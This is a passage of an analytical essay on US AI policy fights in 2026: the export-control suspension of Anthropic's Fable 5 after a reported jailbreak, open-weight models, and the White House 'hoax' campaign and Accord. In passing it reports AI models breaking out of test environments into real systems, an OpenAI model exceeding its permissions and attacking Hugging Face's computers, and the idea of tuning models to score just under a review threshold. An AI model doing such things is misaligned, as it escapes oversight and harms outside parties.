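Safety advocates who turned down Ball's terms have therefore seen the offers improve from disclosure to audits in nine months, and the governors of New York and Illinois have signed safety laws in the meantime. But the advocates still have no federal law. Basu (2026), in *Washington's AI paralysis*, called agreement on one "almost unimaginable this year", and Congress could still pass a law that covers children and jobs but not frontier models.

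Nobody can yet test Leicht's claims about 2028. He wanted accelerationists to help pass a law in the period that begins when the new Congress meets in January 2027. They will have fewer allies in Congress then than they had when Ball made his offer.

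## June to August 2026: Limits on powerful models divide the movement's allies

Anthropic's Mythos models are unusually good at finding flaws in software, which helps both those who repair the flaws and those who exploit them. By May 2026 White House officials had drafted an executive order under which AI companies would show such models to the government before release. Trump was due to sign it on 21 May but called off the ceremony. According to PBS, he told reporters that the United States was ahead of China and he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead". Trump had reportedly changed his mind after calls from technology leaders, including David Sacks, who had left his White House post that spring (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*).

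Trump signed a milder version of the order on 2 June. The May draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model before the developer shared it with other partners, and the final order cut this to 30. Some in the industry had wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. The order covers models that the director of the National Security Agency considers powerful enough at hacking, based on classified tests. Companies may choose whether to take part.

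The official text in the Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), provides that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This clause seemed to protect accelerationists from the licensing they had opposed since 2023. But it limits only that section, and another clause leaves agencies' existing legal powers intact, one of which the Commerce Department used ten days later.

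### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. Fable 5 uses the same underlying model as Mythos 5, with safeguards that are supposed to stop people from using it for hacking. Only selected customers could use Mythos 5 itself.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. It required a licence before any foreign national anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could have access to either model. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone. Lutnick seems to have intended this. The Wall Street Journal reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told him by phone that the company could not keep the model available under those terms, and that Lutnick answered, "That's the point." Mowshowitz quotes the exchange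 in *The Once And Future Fable #3*.

Sacks gave the administration's reasons on X the next day. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) summarises his account. Sacks said that a partner trusted by both sides had found a "jailbreak", a way around Fable's safeguards. He said the administration asked Amodei to fix it or withdraw the model, Amodei refused, and officials then acted "reluctantly". A person close to the White House told the news site Semafor that the partner was Amazon, which has invested billions in Anthropic. Sacks argued that Fable without its safeguards was Mythos, which Anthropic had described as dangerous.

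Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the technique had found only a few minor, already known flaws. It said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws without a jailbreak. It also argued that no company can yet prevent every jailbreak, so applying this standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who had seen Amazon's findings, wrote that they involved prompts designed for defensive work, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026).

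A model that repairs a program also reveals where the program was weak, so work done for defense can also help attackers. The key question is whether Fable gave attackers more help than models already on sale. Mowshowitz suggested testing this by taking real software with a flaw that Mythos can exploit and older models can't, and seeing whether people get further with Fable and the jailbreak than with GPT-5.5. S&P Global reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, defended the order as resting on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". On the public evidence, Anthropic had the stronger case, because Moussouris had read the findings, while Sacks was relaying what officials had told him.

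The order also followed a dispute over autonomous weapons, after which Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, had expelled Anthropic from the Pentagon. Hegseth publicly celebrated the order, but Sacks denied that it was connected to the dispute. The administration's approach to OpenAI two weeks later suggests that concern about hacking was at least part of the motive, although officials treated OpenAI much more gently.

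### Whether using a model counts as an export

Export control law lets the Commerce Department require companies to get a licence before sending sensitive technology abroad. Under the "deemed export" rule, giving such technology to a foreigner inside the United States also counts as an export. The department can impose the requirement on a single company through a confidential "is informed" letter, which takes effect immediately. It had already used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes the June order as the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

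In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) thought the legal framework plausible on its face but doubted that remote use of a model was an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, published after Bloomberg released the letter, was more sceptical. Lutnick had cited a regulation on military-intelligence uses by certain countries, such as Russia and China, but his letter covered every foreign national. Fable's users receive answers to their questions, not the model's weights or code. The department had earlier classified cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

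Its best reply would probably be that access gradually gives the technology away through "distillation", in which a rival sends a model an enormous number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. But the rules exclude the machine-readable form of ordinary software from deemed exports, even though an expert can sometimes reconstruct the original code from it. It is hard to see why the possibility of slow extraction should count for AI and not for other programs.

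The department would also have had a clearer argument under Biden's AI Diffusion Rule, which would have put model weights on the list of controlled technologies. Trump's officials rescinded the rule in May 2025 because they thought it stifled innovation, so when they wanted to restrict a model a year later, they had to stretch rules written for other things. The repeal did not stop the government from acting, but it left companies without a standing rule they could read in advance.

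### The request to OpenAI

On 25 June, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that the White House had asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of government-approved partners. It described this as the first such request to an American company before a release. A source said the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability. OpenAI agreed, and presented the arrangement as voluntary in a blog post that Fortune (2026) quoted. Sam Altman told employees that this was not the company's preferred long-term approach.

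Both sets of restrictions soon ended. In late June Lutnick let named organisations and Anthropic's foreign staff use Mythos 5 again, Tech Policy Press reported. He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. In return Anthropic promised, among other things, to proactively look for and address security risks, according to DW. Fable was available again the next day. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to everyone on 9 July, after more testing by the Commerce Department's AI centre.

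Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had given OpenAI a green light. A White House official objected that "no such permission is required or granted". This was formally correct, since OpenAI had received only a request, but the company had good reason to treat it as an order because the government had just taken a competitor's best product off the market. Fortune called the result "essentially a licensing regime". Unlike an ordinary licensing law, however, it did not tell a company what test it had to pass, how long the decision could take or where to appeal.

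### Sacks, Andreessen and Verdon

In mid-June, Sacks defended the order against Anthropic. But within two weeks, after the request to OpenAI, he recalled that Trump had chosen a pro-innovation strategy a year earlier and warned in a post, "We deviate from that strategy at our peril." Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* quotes the post and describes a pro-AI movement "splintering" over whether national security outweighs the need to keep American companies ahead.

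The two positions are compatible. In June Sacks presented the Fable order as a temporary response to one company's refusal, and said he hoped the model would return quickly. OpenAI had refused nothing, so the request to it looked more like the start of a general policy. Still, Sacks gave his general warning only after the government had moved on from Anthropic, which he had been attacking since October 2025. He was also responding to the milder of the two steps. Mowshowitz had already remarked in his newsletter that Sacks usually argued against this sort of caution except when it hurt Anthropic.

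Marc Andreessen's view is harder to establish. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who had drafted a preemption bill in 2025, complained that Andreessen had treated Biden's reporting requirement as an existential threat to American AI. Yet, according to Ball, he called worldwide export controls "based", internet slang for admirably bold, when they hit people he disliked. Ball, an angry opponent, was paraphrasing Andreessen. Coinlive, a cryptocurrency news site, described an Andreessen post from about the same time as ironic praise for regulation that reached no single conclusion. If he was joking, officials could not tell from the post whether he objected.

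According to Techdirt, Andreessen said in 2024 that he had "confirmed" Trump's AI policy with him over dinner. Trump repealed Biden's reporting rules as promised, but his commerce secretary later forced a company to withdraw a model.

Guillaume Verdon's principles also gave him reasons both to oppose and to welcome a cabinet secretary's secret letter. He feared anyone with the power to stop AI, which was a strong reason to oppose the letter. But he also thought Anthropic had got too far ahead of its rivals, and the letter held Anthropic back for eighteen days. That is a poor reason to welcome it, since a government that can disable the leading company's model can do the same to a challenger's.

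Verdon also held that nobody could stop progress. Nate Soares, who warns of human extinction from AI, drew the opposite lesson from the Fable order: "Inaction yesterday does not imply inaction today." The order showed that a government can remove a leading model within hours, but it did not slow development in China, where Moonshot AI released a powerful new model in July.

### Clear rules or official discretion

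Adam Thierer, a think-tank scholar who had long opposed AI regulation, objected to the order on principle. He thought Anthropic had encouraged government control for years, and he understood why people were tempted to say it deserved what it got. But he called the order "truly outrageous" and warned that Washington was centralising control over advanced computing. Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, said by contrast that some things mattered more than revenue and a company's valuation before going public.

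Investors mostly complained about unpredictability. Paul Kedrosky, a venture capitalist, told Axios that the restrictions were "hugely bearish", since a lab is worth less if officials can delay its most valuable product. Mark Pincus, who has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, supported clear regulation but said it was "hard to build when there's a moving target". Dan Shipper, who runs an AI subscription business, thought government involvement was important as long as it struck the right balance between safety and access. In these remarks, none of the three asked the government to stay out altogether.

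Siméon Campos, an AI start-up founder, pointed out that even with clear rules, companies might game whatever benchmark the government used. A company could train a model to score just below the hacking threshold and release it without review. Officials with discretion could notice this, but they could also punish a company for its politics. Neil Chilson, a lawyer who favours light regulation, compared approval without standards to a beauty contest in which companies compete to please the regulator. Mowshowitz also quotes Jessica Tillipman, an expert on government contracts, who argued that "absolute discretion is not deregulation" and expected it to lead to an overreaction and heavier rules later.

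This was awkward for accelerationists who had spent three years fighting legislation. Anthropic, which they accused of wanting too much regulation, asked for a law that would let the government block unsafe releases through a "transparent, fair, clear" process. Rozenshtein also wanted Congress to set standards. Investors who ask for predictable rules therefore have some common ground with the safety advocates Leading the Future campaigns against. They would probably disagree about what the rules should require, since a power to block releases is much stronger than a duty to publish a safety plan. A new law would not have prevented the Fable order unless Congress had also limited the older powers that Lutnick used.

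### The camps on the American right

The American Conservative's *How AI Is Splitting the Right* divides conservatives into three camps. The skeptics come mainly from the religious and populist right, and include Senator Josh Hawley and Governors Ron DeSantis of Florida and Spencer Cox of Utah. They worry about jobs, families and the power of large technology companies, and want measures such as limits on children's use of chatbots. The techno-optimists, including Sacks, Andreessen and Ball, expect AI to cure diseases and bring rapid growth, and believe any hesitation could hand China the lead. They are the smallest camp but have the most money and the best access to the White House.

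Most elected Republicans are in the third camp, which is generally pro-business and has few firm views on AI. They usually side with the techno-optimists but make minor concessions to worried voters, such as asking data centres to pay more for electricity. The other two camps have to compete for this group's support because it is large and open to persuasion.

The allies divide differently over national security. Sacks and Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, want to sell advanced chips to China. The American Enterprise Institute and the Hudson Institute, which are otherwise friendly to AI, oppose the sales. Techno-optimists and skeptics also disagree among themselves about whether the government should own shares in AI companies. Some of the magazine's sources thought Sacks's departure had left a "power vacuum" on AI.

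That would help to explain why Lutnick, rather than Hawley or Steve Bannon, took Fable offline in June. He gave security as the reason, although his administration had promised to speed up AI. Accelerationists had used the argument about a race with China against every state safety bill. That argument supports fast development, but it also supports keeping the best models away from foreigners. People who agree completely about speed can still disagree about which matters more.

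### Kimi K3 and the open-weights letters

Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, announced Kimi K3 on 16 July and released its weights eleven days later. It had 2.8 trillion parameters and was then the world's largest open-weight model. It beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 on a leaderboard for building web pages, and cost less than a tenth as much to use as Fable 5. American AI shares lost about $470 billion in three days. These details come from an interview with Zheng Ge, a Chinese law professor, in Huxiu's *4700亿美元蒸发后, 美国终于暴露封杀中国AI的真实算盘* (2026). Zheng strongly favours open models and attributes most of the alarm in Washington to lost profits.

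Michael Kratsios, the White House science director who had helped draft the national framework, accused Moonshot of distilling American models on a large scale. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, threatened financial sanctions. Lutnick was more cautious this time. According to the Internet Governance Project (2026), executives at Anthropic and OpenAI also warned Washington privately about distillation. Amodei publicly called for tighter chip controls, action against distillation and compulsory safety tests for every model before release. But he said Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open weights.

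Zheng calls Amodei's position "selective deceleration" because its burdens would fall on other people. That is only partly fair, since compulsory testing for every model would cover Anthropic's models too, although a large company can pay for tests more easily than a university can. Anthropic could also switch Fable off in an evening, whereas Moonshot can't recall the weights it has released.

Opponents of a ban organised quickly. On 22 July nearly 200 start-ups warned the White House that many American companies would not survive without Chinese open models. Two days later Huang published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, which urged the government not to restrict open-weight models. The signatories included Microsoft, IBM, Dell, Meta, Palantir and Hugging Face, but not Anthropic. Zheng counts 25 companies, while the Internet Governance Project counts more than 100,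 including Google and Cisco.

Many signatories had commercial reasons to support the letter. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model, so cheaper models mean more customers. Palantir needs models that it can install in its own systems and that no supplier can withdraw. There was also a security argument for the letter. Zheng describes an incident that summer in which an OpenAI model exceeded its permissions during a test and attacked the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack, safeguards on several commercial models blocked the material, so the company used an open Chinese model on its own machines.

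Ball, by then head of strategic futures at OpenAI, argued that the open models were "inherently decelerationist". He reasoned that if a laboratory expects to earn $20 billion from a new model and a free competitor takes half of that, it has $10 billion less to spend on training the next one. He said, half jokingly, that he was surprised to see self-described accelerationists cheering. He also suggested that the government create regulatory risk around Chinese models so that American companies would avoid them. This was the same kind of uncertainty created by the order against Anthropic, which he had called "cartoonish" in June.

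Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, replied that open models reduce the leading companies' profits but let far more people use AI. E/acc's founders wanted both rapid progress and widely dispersed power, and had assumed that competition would produce both. If Ball is right, an accelerationist may have to choose between the fastest possible progress at the frontier and the widest possible access. Ball's argument is weaker if cheap models greatly increase total demand, or if competition forces the leading laboratories to work faster. He was also defending his employer's business.

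Chinese progress also weakened the case for the June restrictions. Axios had already reported two security evaluations that found Chinese systems as capable as the best American ones at cybersecurity. If that is right, withholding an American model does little to stop a determined attacker and leaves defenders with fewer tools. A ban on Chinese weights would have a similar weakness, because criminals would keep their copies after law-abiding companies deleted theirs.

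## September 2026: The White House calls AI fears a hoax

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, after three years of research there and at OpenAI, and gave his reasons on X. He wrote that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He said some people working on AI thought it could threaten human life by the end of the decade. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to an Associated Press report in Fortune, *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). That summer, both companies had announced that some of their models had broken out of test environments and into real computer systems, which made his warning harder to dismiss as speculation.

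Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet (Stanciuc 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. Within a week, Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, some of the most powerful people in the industry, had also called for slower development. Accelerationists had long treated such calls as fringe.

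The first organised reply came from *All-In*, a podcast David Sacks hosts with three other investors. On 11 September they spent much of an episode portraying the alarm as an orchestrated "doomer" campaign. Sacks had left his White House post in the spring, but *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda* (Basu, 2026) describes him as a powerful outside adviser with direct access to the president.

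Trump joined in on Monday 14 September, writing on his Truth Social network, "I am the Hoax Buster." He promised to break the hoax that AI would destroy the world and that robots would march into cities, and compared these fears to warnings about climate change, according to the Agence France-Presse report in RTL Today, *'I am the hoax buster'* (2026). The same day he phoned Jensen Huang, who was on stage at *All-In*'s conference in Los Angeles and put him on speaker. "The whole thing is a hoax," Trump said. He blamed efforts to slow AI on politics or a Chinese scheme, The Straits Times reported in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang puts Trump on speakerphone while downplaying AI risks* (2026).

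Huang was milder. He praised Coxon's "great courage" and said that companies should pause or pace their work if they felt it was out of control. But he called predictions of the end of the world "not grounded in science". Scribner (2026), in *Trump and Jensen Huang unite against AI doomers in surprise on-stage call*, adds that Nvidia has an enormous stake in AI's success.

Officials soon named effective altruism as the enemy. An X account of the technology office of the Department of War, the administration's name for the Defense Department, posted "Americanism, not effective altruism". Emil Michael, an under secretary there, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology. On 16 September Sacks suggested that Coxon's resignation had been "orchestrated", according to *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026). The next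 day, *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) reported that the administration was using memes to cast effective altruists as the enemy.

The campaign drew on four arguments that accelerationists had made for years: their critics are cultists, regulation protects large companies, China will win if America slows down, and AI will make people rich. Each appeals to a different audience, and some are hard to reconcile.

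### Critics as cultists and "doomers"

In the week of 21 September, a memo attacking effective altruism circulated in the White House. Curi and Caputo (2026) obtained a copy and reported in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* that its author was a political adviser to Trump who does not work at the White House. The memo blames the movement for building an "AI-doom pipeline" and accuses it of putting "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families" and possible machine minds over Americans. It names Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, among the people who built the movement's network.

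This argument is aimed at conservatives who have no particular view on AI but do have views on abortion, veganism and foreign aid, all of which the memo or its author's allies could connect with effective altruism. Curi and Caputo say the memo's author wrote it with Trump in mind. The argument is that people who warn about AI should be judged by whom they associate with, so it can be made without discussing whether the warning is true.

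Some of the connections are real. Daniela Amodei's husband once led Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which funded AI safety work. *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) cites an earlier finding by *Time* that Anthropic's first staff and funders had deep ties to effective altruism. But neither she nor Dario Amodei identifies as an effective altruist. Open Philanthropy also reportedly gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, which would be odd if it were part of a conspiracy against AI. And developers' views on shrimp welfare have no bearing on whether their model can break out of a test environment.

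Sacks's suggestion about Coxon is more specific and needs more specific evidence. The fullest public case for coordination came six weeks later in the Stanford Review, a conservative student newspaper. *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (Wang, 2026) alleges a premeditated effort to win public support for a government-imposed slowdown through a network of political committees, philanthropies, research groups and advocacy organisations. Such a network exists, and parts of it certainly plan campaigns together, as lobbies do. But common funding does not show that anyone arranged a resignation. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, so it is hard to see why it would want its head of alignment science to announce that the company had no plan. An outside group might have helped Coxon with publicity, but that would not make his account of the company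 false.

Republican lawmakers had little reason to defend effective altruism, but some had already taken up its concern about AI risk. Josh Hawley had sponsored a bill with the Democrat Richard Blumenthal that included proposals on frontier safety, and Jay Obernolte's FRONTIER Act would require large developers to manage catastrophic risks. Sanders argued that "the very people building this technology" admitted the danger. That is a good answer to the charge of cultishness, since Altman and Musk do not seem to belong to a cult, although builders can be wrong about their own inventions.

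The clearest objection from a policymaker to accelerationist language itself is still Gina Raimondo's 2023 remark that "effective acceleration" was too dangerous for AI. The September campaign may have done a different kind of damage. Basu reports a fear inside AI companies that people will come to hear any warning about catastrophic risk as an attack on Trump. Republicans would then suffer politically for supporting even a modest safety rule, including the kind accelerationists might need to offer in exchange for preemption.

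### Regulation as a favour to large companies

On the day of his "Hoax Buster" post, Trump also asked why the heads of AI companies would ever want regulation (Stan, 2026, *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears*). Accelerationists answer that rules keep out competitors. This argument appeals to founders of small companies, and also to populists and left-wing critics of monopoly who would not normally side with venture capitalists. Huang had made a similar argument a week earlier. "What better way to create demand than to create a problem," he said, suggesting that alarm about AI and cybersecurity was good for the security business.

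Huang's point has some merit, since a company that calls its product terrifyingly powerful is also advertising it. Coxon anticipated this criticism and denied that his warning was a "marketing stunt".

But competition gives a company another reason to ask for rules, because they would make its rivals wait for tests too. This matches Coxon's complaint that OpenAI and Anthropic cared more about beating each other than about safety. A company that wanted to keep out newcomers would ask for rules that cover small developers, whereas a slowdown limited to the most capable models would mainly restrict the companies asking for it and give their rivals time to catch up.

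The charge is also hard to reconcile with the memo, because a cultist sincerely believes in the danger while a monopolist only pretends to. The industry may contain both, but the accelerationists who combined the two charges seldom said which people they meant.

Politicians in both parties have taken the worry about start-ups seriously without rejecting all rules. Obernolte's bill and New York's RAISE Act exempt small developers from the heaviest duties, which answers most of the objection, at least for rules on frontier models.

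### The race with China

The claim that any slowdown would hand the lead to China has the widest appeal in Congress, because Republicans and Democrats both want to stay ahead. According to Scribner, it was also the administration's main policy objection to the AI safety movement in September. The claim turns a question about risk into one about patriotism, as does the phrase "Americanism, not effective altruism."

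Chris Hyams, who used to run the job site Indeed, called this argument a "self-serving con" in *The real AI threat isn't China, it's accelerationism* (Hyams, 2026). He sits on the board of Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that supports AI rules. He points out that Chinese companies own an estimated 5% of the world's AI computing capacity, and that the administration warning about China had reopened sales of Nvidia's chips to Chinese buyers. He also argues that Chinese developers advance largely by distilling American models, so they would probably slow down if American companies did.

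Hyams is too confident that China is "not close to catching up", given how well Kimi K3 and other Chinese systems had done that summer. His point about distillation is better but limited, because a developer that copies the leader can catch up while the leader pauses, and may then be able to make progress on its own.

The effect of a delay depends on its length and the size of the lead. If Chinese laboratories are nine months behind and American ones spend three extra months on testing, the Americans are still six months ahead. If the Chinese are only two months behind, the same delay erases the lead. The White House spokesman Kush Desai told Basu that America's lead had widened since Trump took office. If Desai is right, the country can be more cautious than before without losing its lead, though no one in the administration drew that conclusion.

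Politicians have often accepted the goal but rejected the inference, as 17 Republican governors did when they opposed the moratorium in 2025. Some of the Republicans who worry most about Beijing also take advanced AI very seriously. Leicht noted in *The Devil You Know* that members of the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party had revived safety advocates' hopes of addressing frontier risk through national security. If a technology is powerful enough to decide a contest between great powers, its power is also a reason to make sure it works as intended.

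### Abundance

Accelerationists make their most hopeful argument to workers, consumers and local officials. Trump told Huang's audience that data centres "make people wealthy, and they make states wealthy", and called them the oil of the next 20 to 25 years, according to The Jerusalem Post's *'China, Democrats hoax'*. Huang promised that "every industry, every company, every state" would win. Curi and Caputo report that Huang and Microsoft's head, Satya Nadella, were trying to build a more positive message because of a growing populist backlash.

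The promise is the one that most plausibly comes from the movement's own beliefs, since e/acc began with the hope that growth would relieve poverty. It is also the easiest for a voter to check. A data centre can bring a county a great deal of tax revenue, and it employs many people during construction but far fewer once it is running. Many states exempt its equipment from sales tax, which reduces what they gain. Extra state revenue will not make a household feel richer if its electricity bill has gone up.

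Politicians who answer to those households were less enthusiastic. In December 2025, Sanders called for a national moratorium on new data centres, and Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, proposed letting local governments in the state refuse them. Neither position depended on believing that AI would turn against humans, so calling that fear a hoax did not answer either man.

Hyams thinks accelerationists turned to arguments about China because they learned that the moral version of the abundance argument, Andreessen's claim that delay is murder, is a "political loser". That is plausible, although Andreessen was already writing about American strength in 2023, and Trump made both arguments in a single phone call.

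### Why effective altruists?

Leicht argued in October 2025 that effective altruists were a safe target because, unlike people worried about jobs or children, they had no allies among Republican lawmakers.

The administration was consistently more careful with concerns that had Republican voters behind them. In September, officials ridiculed fears of killer robots and the memo ridiculed concern for shrimp, but neither dismissed parents' worries about chatbots. The administration's executive order of December 2025 had left child safety laws alone, and its framework of March 2026 had promised federal protections for children.

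Trump's own remarks fit less well. He praised data centres, which divide Republicans, and called fears of an AI takeover a hoax, although some of his supporters held them. Steve Bannon had signed a public statement in October 2025 calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. Hawley's bill is another sign that Leicht's 2025 claim that there were "no AI safety senators" was already becoming less true, though Leicht doubted that populists would hold to such proposals if they had to govern. By attacking "effective altruism", Trump's allies could criticise a belief that Bannon and Hawley partly shared without mentioning either of them.

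Effective altruism had few defenders on the left either. *What's the Matter With Effective Altruism?* (Futrelle, 2026), in The Nation, argues that the movement's excesses are far worse than the doomerism Trump complained of. *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* (Gyauch-Lewis, 2026), in The New Republic, argues that rich technologists embraced it to justify hoarding wealth. A Democratic donor with money in an AI company told Curi and Caputo that effective altruists' beliefs were "crazy" and "dangerous". The movement is also still associated with Sam Bankman-Fried, its best-known donor, who went to prison for fraud. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of effective altruists in which 70% leaned left, 75% were white, 68.8% were male and the average age was 32. Leicht's explanation, which is about Republicans, therefore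 probably understates how easy a target effective altruists were.

Real policy disagreement, as well as convenience, helps explain the attacks. Organisations with ties to effective altruism had spent years and large sums on AI safety, and many of their staff wanted binding rules that the administration thought would help China. The attacks also came within days of a demand for slower development. An official who sincerely believed that a slowdown would lose the race had good reason to attack the people he thought responsible for the idea.

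Policy does not explain why the memo put Amodei at the centre of the movement, though, because Altman, Hassabis and Musk had also asked for a slowdown. Anthropic had fallen out with the Pentagon and then with the Commerce Department earlier in the year, and one senior official told Curi and Caputo that White House staff had advised against a meeting with the president because "Dario's a little too weird". Hegseth, who had expelled the company from the Pentagon, was continuing an old quarrel when he accused effective altruists of using "sanctimonious rhetoric" to "strong arm" the military.

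Money is another possible motive. Kaloi (2026), in *Wall Street Journal Reports Officials Researched David Sacks*, relays a report that Trump officials had privately looked into whether Sacks could profit from blocking AI regulation, though that does not mean they found anything. Forlini mentions a broader worry in the administration that a slowdown could bring down a stock market that AI shares had pushed up. Financial motives would explain opposition to regulation, but not why populists, who threatened the same profits, got gentler treatment. Leicht's explanation still best accounts for that difference.

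### Opinion before and after the campaign

Americans were wary of AI well before September 2026. The Pew Research Center has asked for several years whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. In June 2025, 50% of the 5,023 adults surveyed were more concerned and 10% were more excited. The parties did not yet differ much, with 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats more concerned.

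The share who were more concerned was 37% in 2021 and 38% in late 2022, then rose to 52% by August 2023. The rise coincided with the release of ChatGPT and the first open letters about extinction, and Pew's figures can't be used to separate their effects. The share then hardly moved for two years, a period that included *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, the fight over SB 1047 and heavy spending by safety groups. Sacks claimed in November 2025 that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" had been turning the country against AI in those years, but neither any such effort nor the accelerationists' replies made a visible difference to this measure.

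Gallup asked 3,128 adults about the accelerationists' central trade-off in the spring of 2025, in a survey for the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that works on technology and national security. Asked to choose, 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, and 9% wanted the fastest possible development even if that meant fewer rules. The wording favors the first answer a little, because "safety" and "data security" sound like things nobody would give up, but the margin is still very large. About four in five also thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. People seem to share the accelerationists' concern about competition without concluding that the country should loosen its rules to develop AI faster.

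Surveys like these measure opinion, but testing how a message changes it requires an experiment that gives different messages to randomly chosen groups. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich ran three such experiments, with 10,800 participants in all, and published them in 2025 as *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. Participants read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic danger, a cause of present harms, or a benefit. The catastrophe headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which concerned them more throughout.

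This partly supports Sacks, since warnings of doom can evidently change minds, at least for the length of an online survey. It also suggests that silencing the doomers would leave most of the public's worries unchanged. But Hoes and Gilardi tested warnings and promises, not attacks on the people who give the warnings, and the September campaign consisted largely of such attacks.

The evidence on the campaign's effect is thin. Forlini writes that feeling against AI seemed to grow after the campaign began, and cites a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. Forlini gives neither the sample nor the exact question. One poll also cannot show growth without an earlier poll that used the same question, and any growth could have come from Coxon's warning, which had reached an enormous audience only days before Trump's reply. The poll is good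 evidence that the word "hoax" had not persuaded most people, but it does not show that the word backfired.

It is also unclear whether the campaign hurt effective altruism. Peter Singer, the philosopher who helped inspire the movement, answered the Department of War's post in *The critics of the effective altruism movement don't understand it* (Jamil, 2026). He cited The Economist for the claim that most people who know the movement's principles support them, while Trump's approval rating stood at minus 26. The comparison favors his side, because people who have learned about effective altruism are not typical voters, whereas nearly everyone has an opinion of Trump. But The Economist had also just put the movement on its cover, and the White House had helped make it better known while trying to portray it as an obscure sect.

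A better test would be to repeat Pew's question and compare the answers by party. If the campaign worked as presumably intended, concern should fall among Republicans, who are most receptive to Trump, and stay level or rise among Democrats. That would win accelerationists some Republican votes in Congress but lose them Democratic votes that they need for preemption.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September, fifteen days after calling the fears a hoax, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with leading technology companies. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

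The policy was far more cautious than the talk of a hoax, since it involved outside auditors. Anthropic was one of the six, although Trump's allies had circulated a memo against its chief executive only the week before. Trump had partly blamed China for the fears, but according to Hyams he was also due to discuss AI with Xi Jinping at the White House that month. Leicht had noticed a similar gap in 2025, when he told safety advocates to look past the "theatrics" because the administration's officials had written the AI Action Plan, not another *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*.

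It is uncertain how much the Accord will require. The companies must have auditors in place a month before the minimum standards are due, so they may have to choose without knowing exactly what the auditors will check. The Accord is voluntary, so a company that breaks it risks embarrassment and perhaps the president's anger, but no fine. Illinois will require audits by law, but only from 2028, after the Accord's auditors are due to be in place.

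Accelerationists could accept these terms more easily than a statute, because the Accord creates no licensing agency and puts no duties on start-ups. Accelerationists can also cite it when a senator asks what the industry is doing about safety. But it does not override any state law, and a later president can ignore it. Safety advocates can now point out that the six companies have agreed in principle to outside audits, which makes it harder for any of those companies to call a law requiring audits unworkable.

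### Calling AI "Super Intelligence"

The Accord takes its name from an executive order that Trump signed the same day. The law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026) that the order directs federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The order does not change the legal definition, so existing laws and contracts still cover the same systems. Trump had been using the phrase for at least a week. Raw Story's *Trump scoffs at AI apocalypse warnings* (2026) reported that on 21 September he vowed to speed up "super intelligence" and insisted that robots would not be attacking anyone soon.

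The new name sounds like praise, which suits a president who wants people to be proud of the technology. It also borrows the researchers' word for AI that far surpasses humans, which Coxon warned about and Bannon wanted to ban. Under the order, an agency would use almost the same word for a program that sorts benefit claims. No public evidence shows that Trump meant to confuse the two, but the confusion helps his side of the argument. A senator who proposes to ban superintelligence, as Sanders has, will have to explain that the bill would not cover the claims program.

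## August 2025 to November 2026: Leading the Future and the elections

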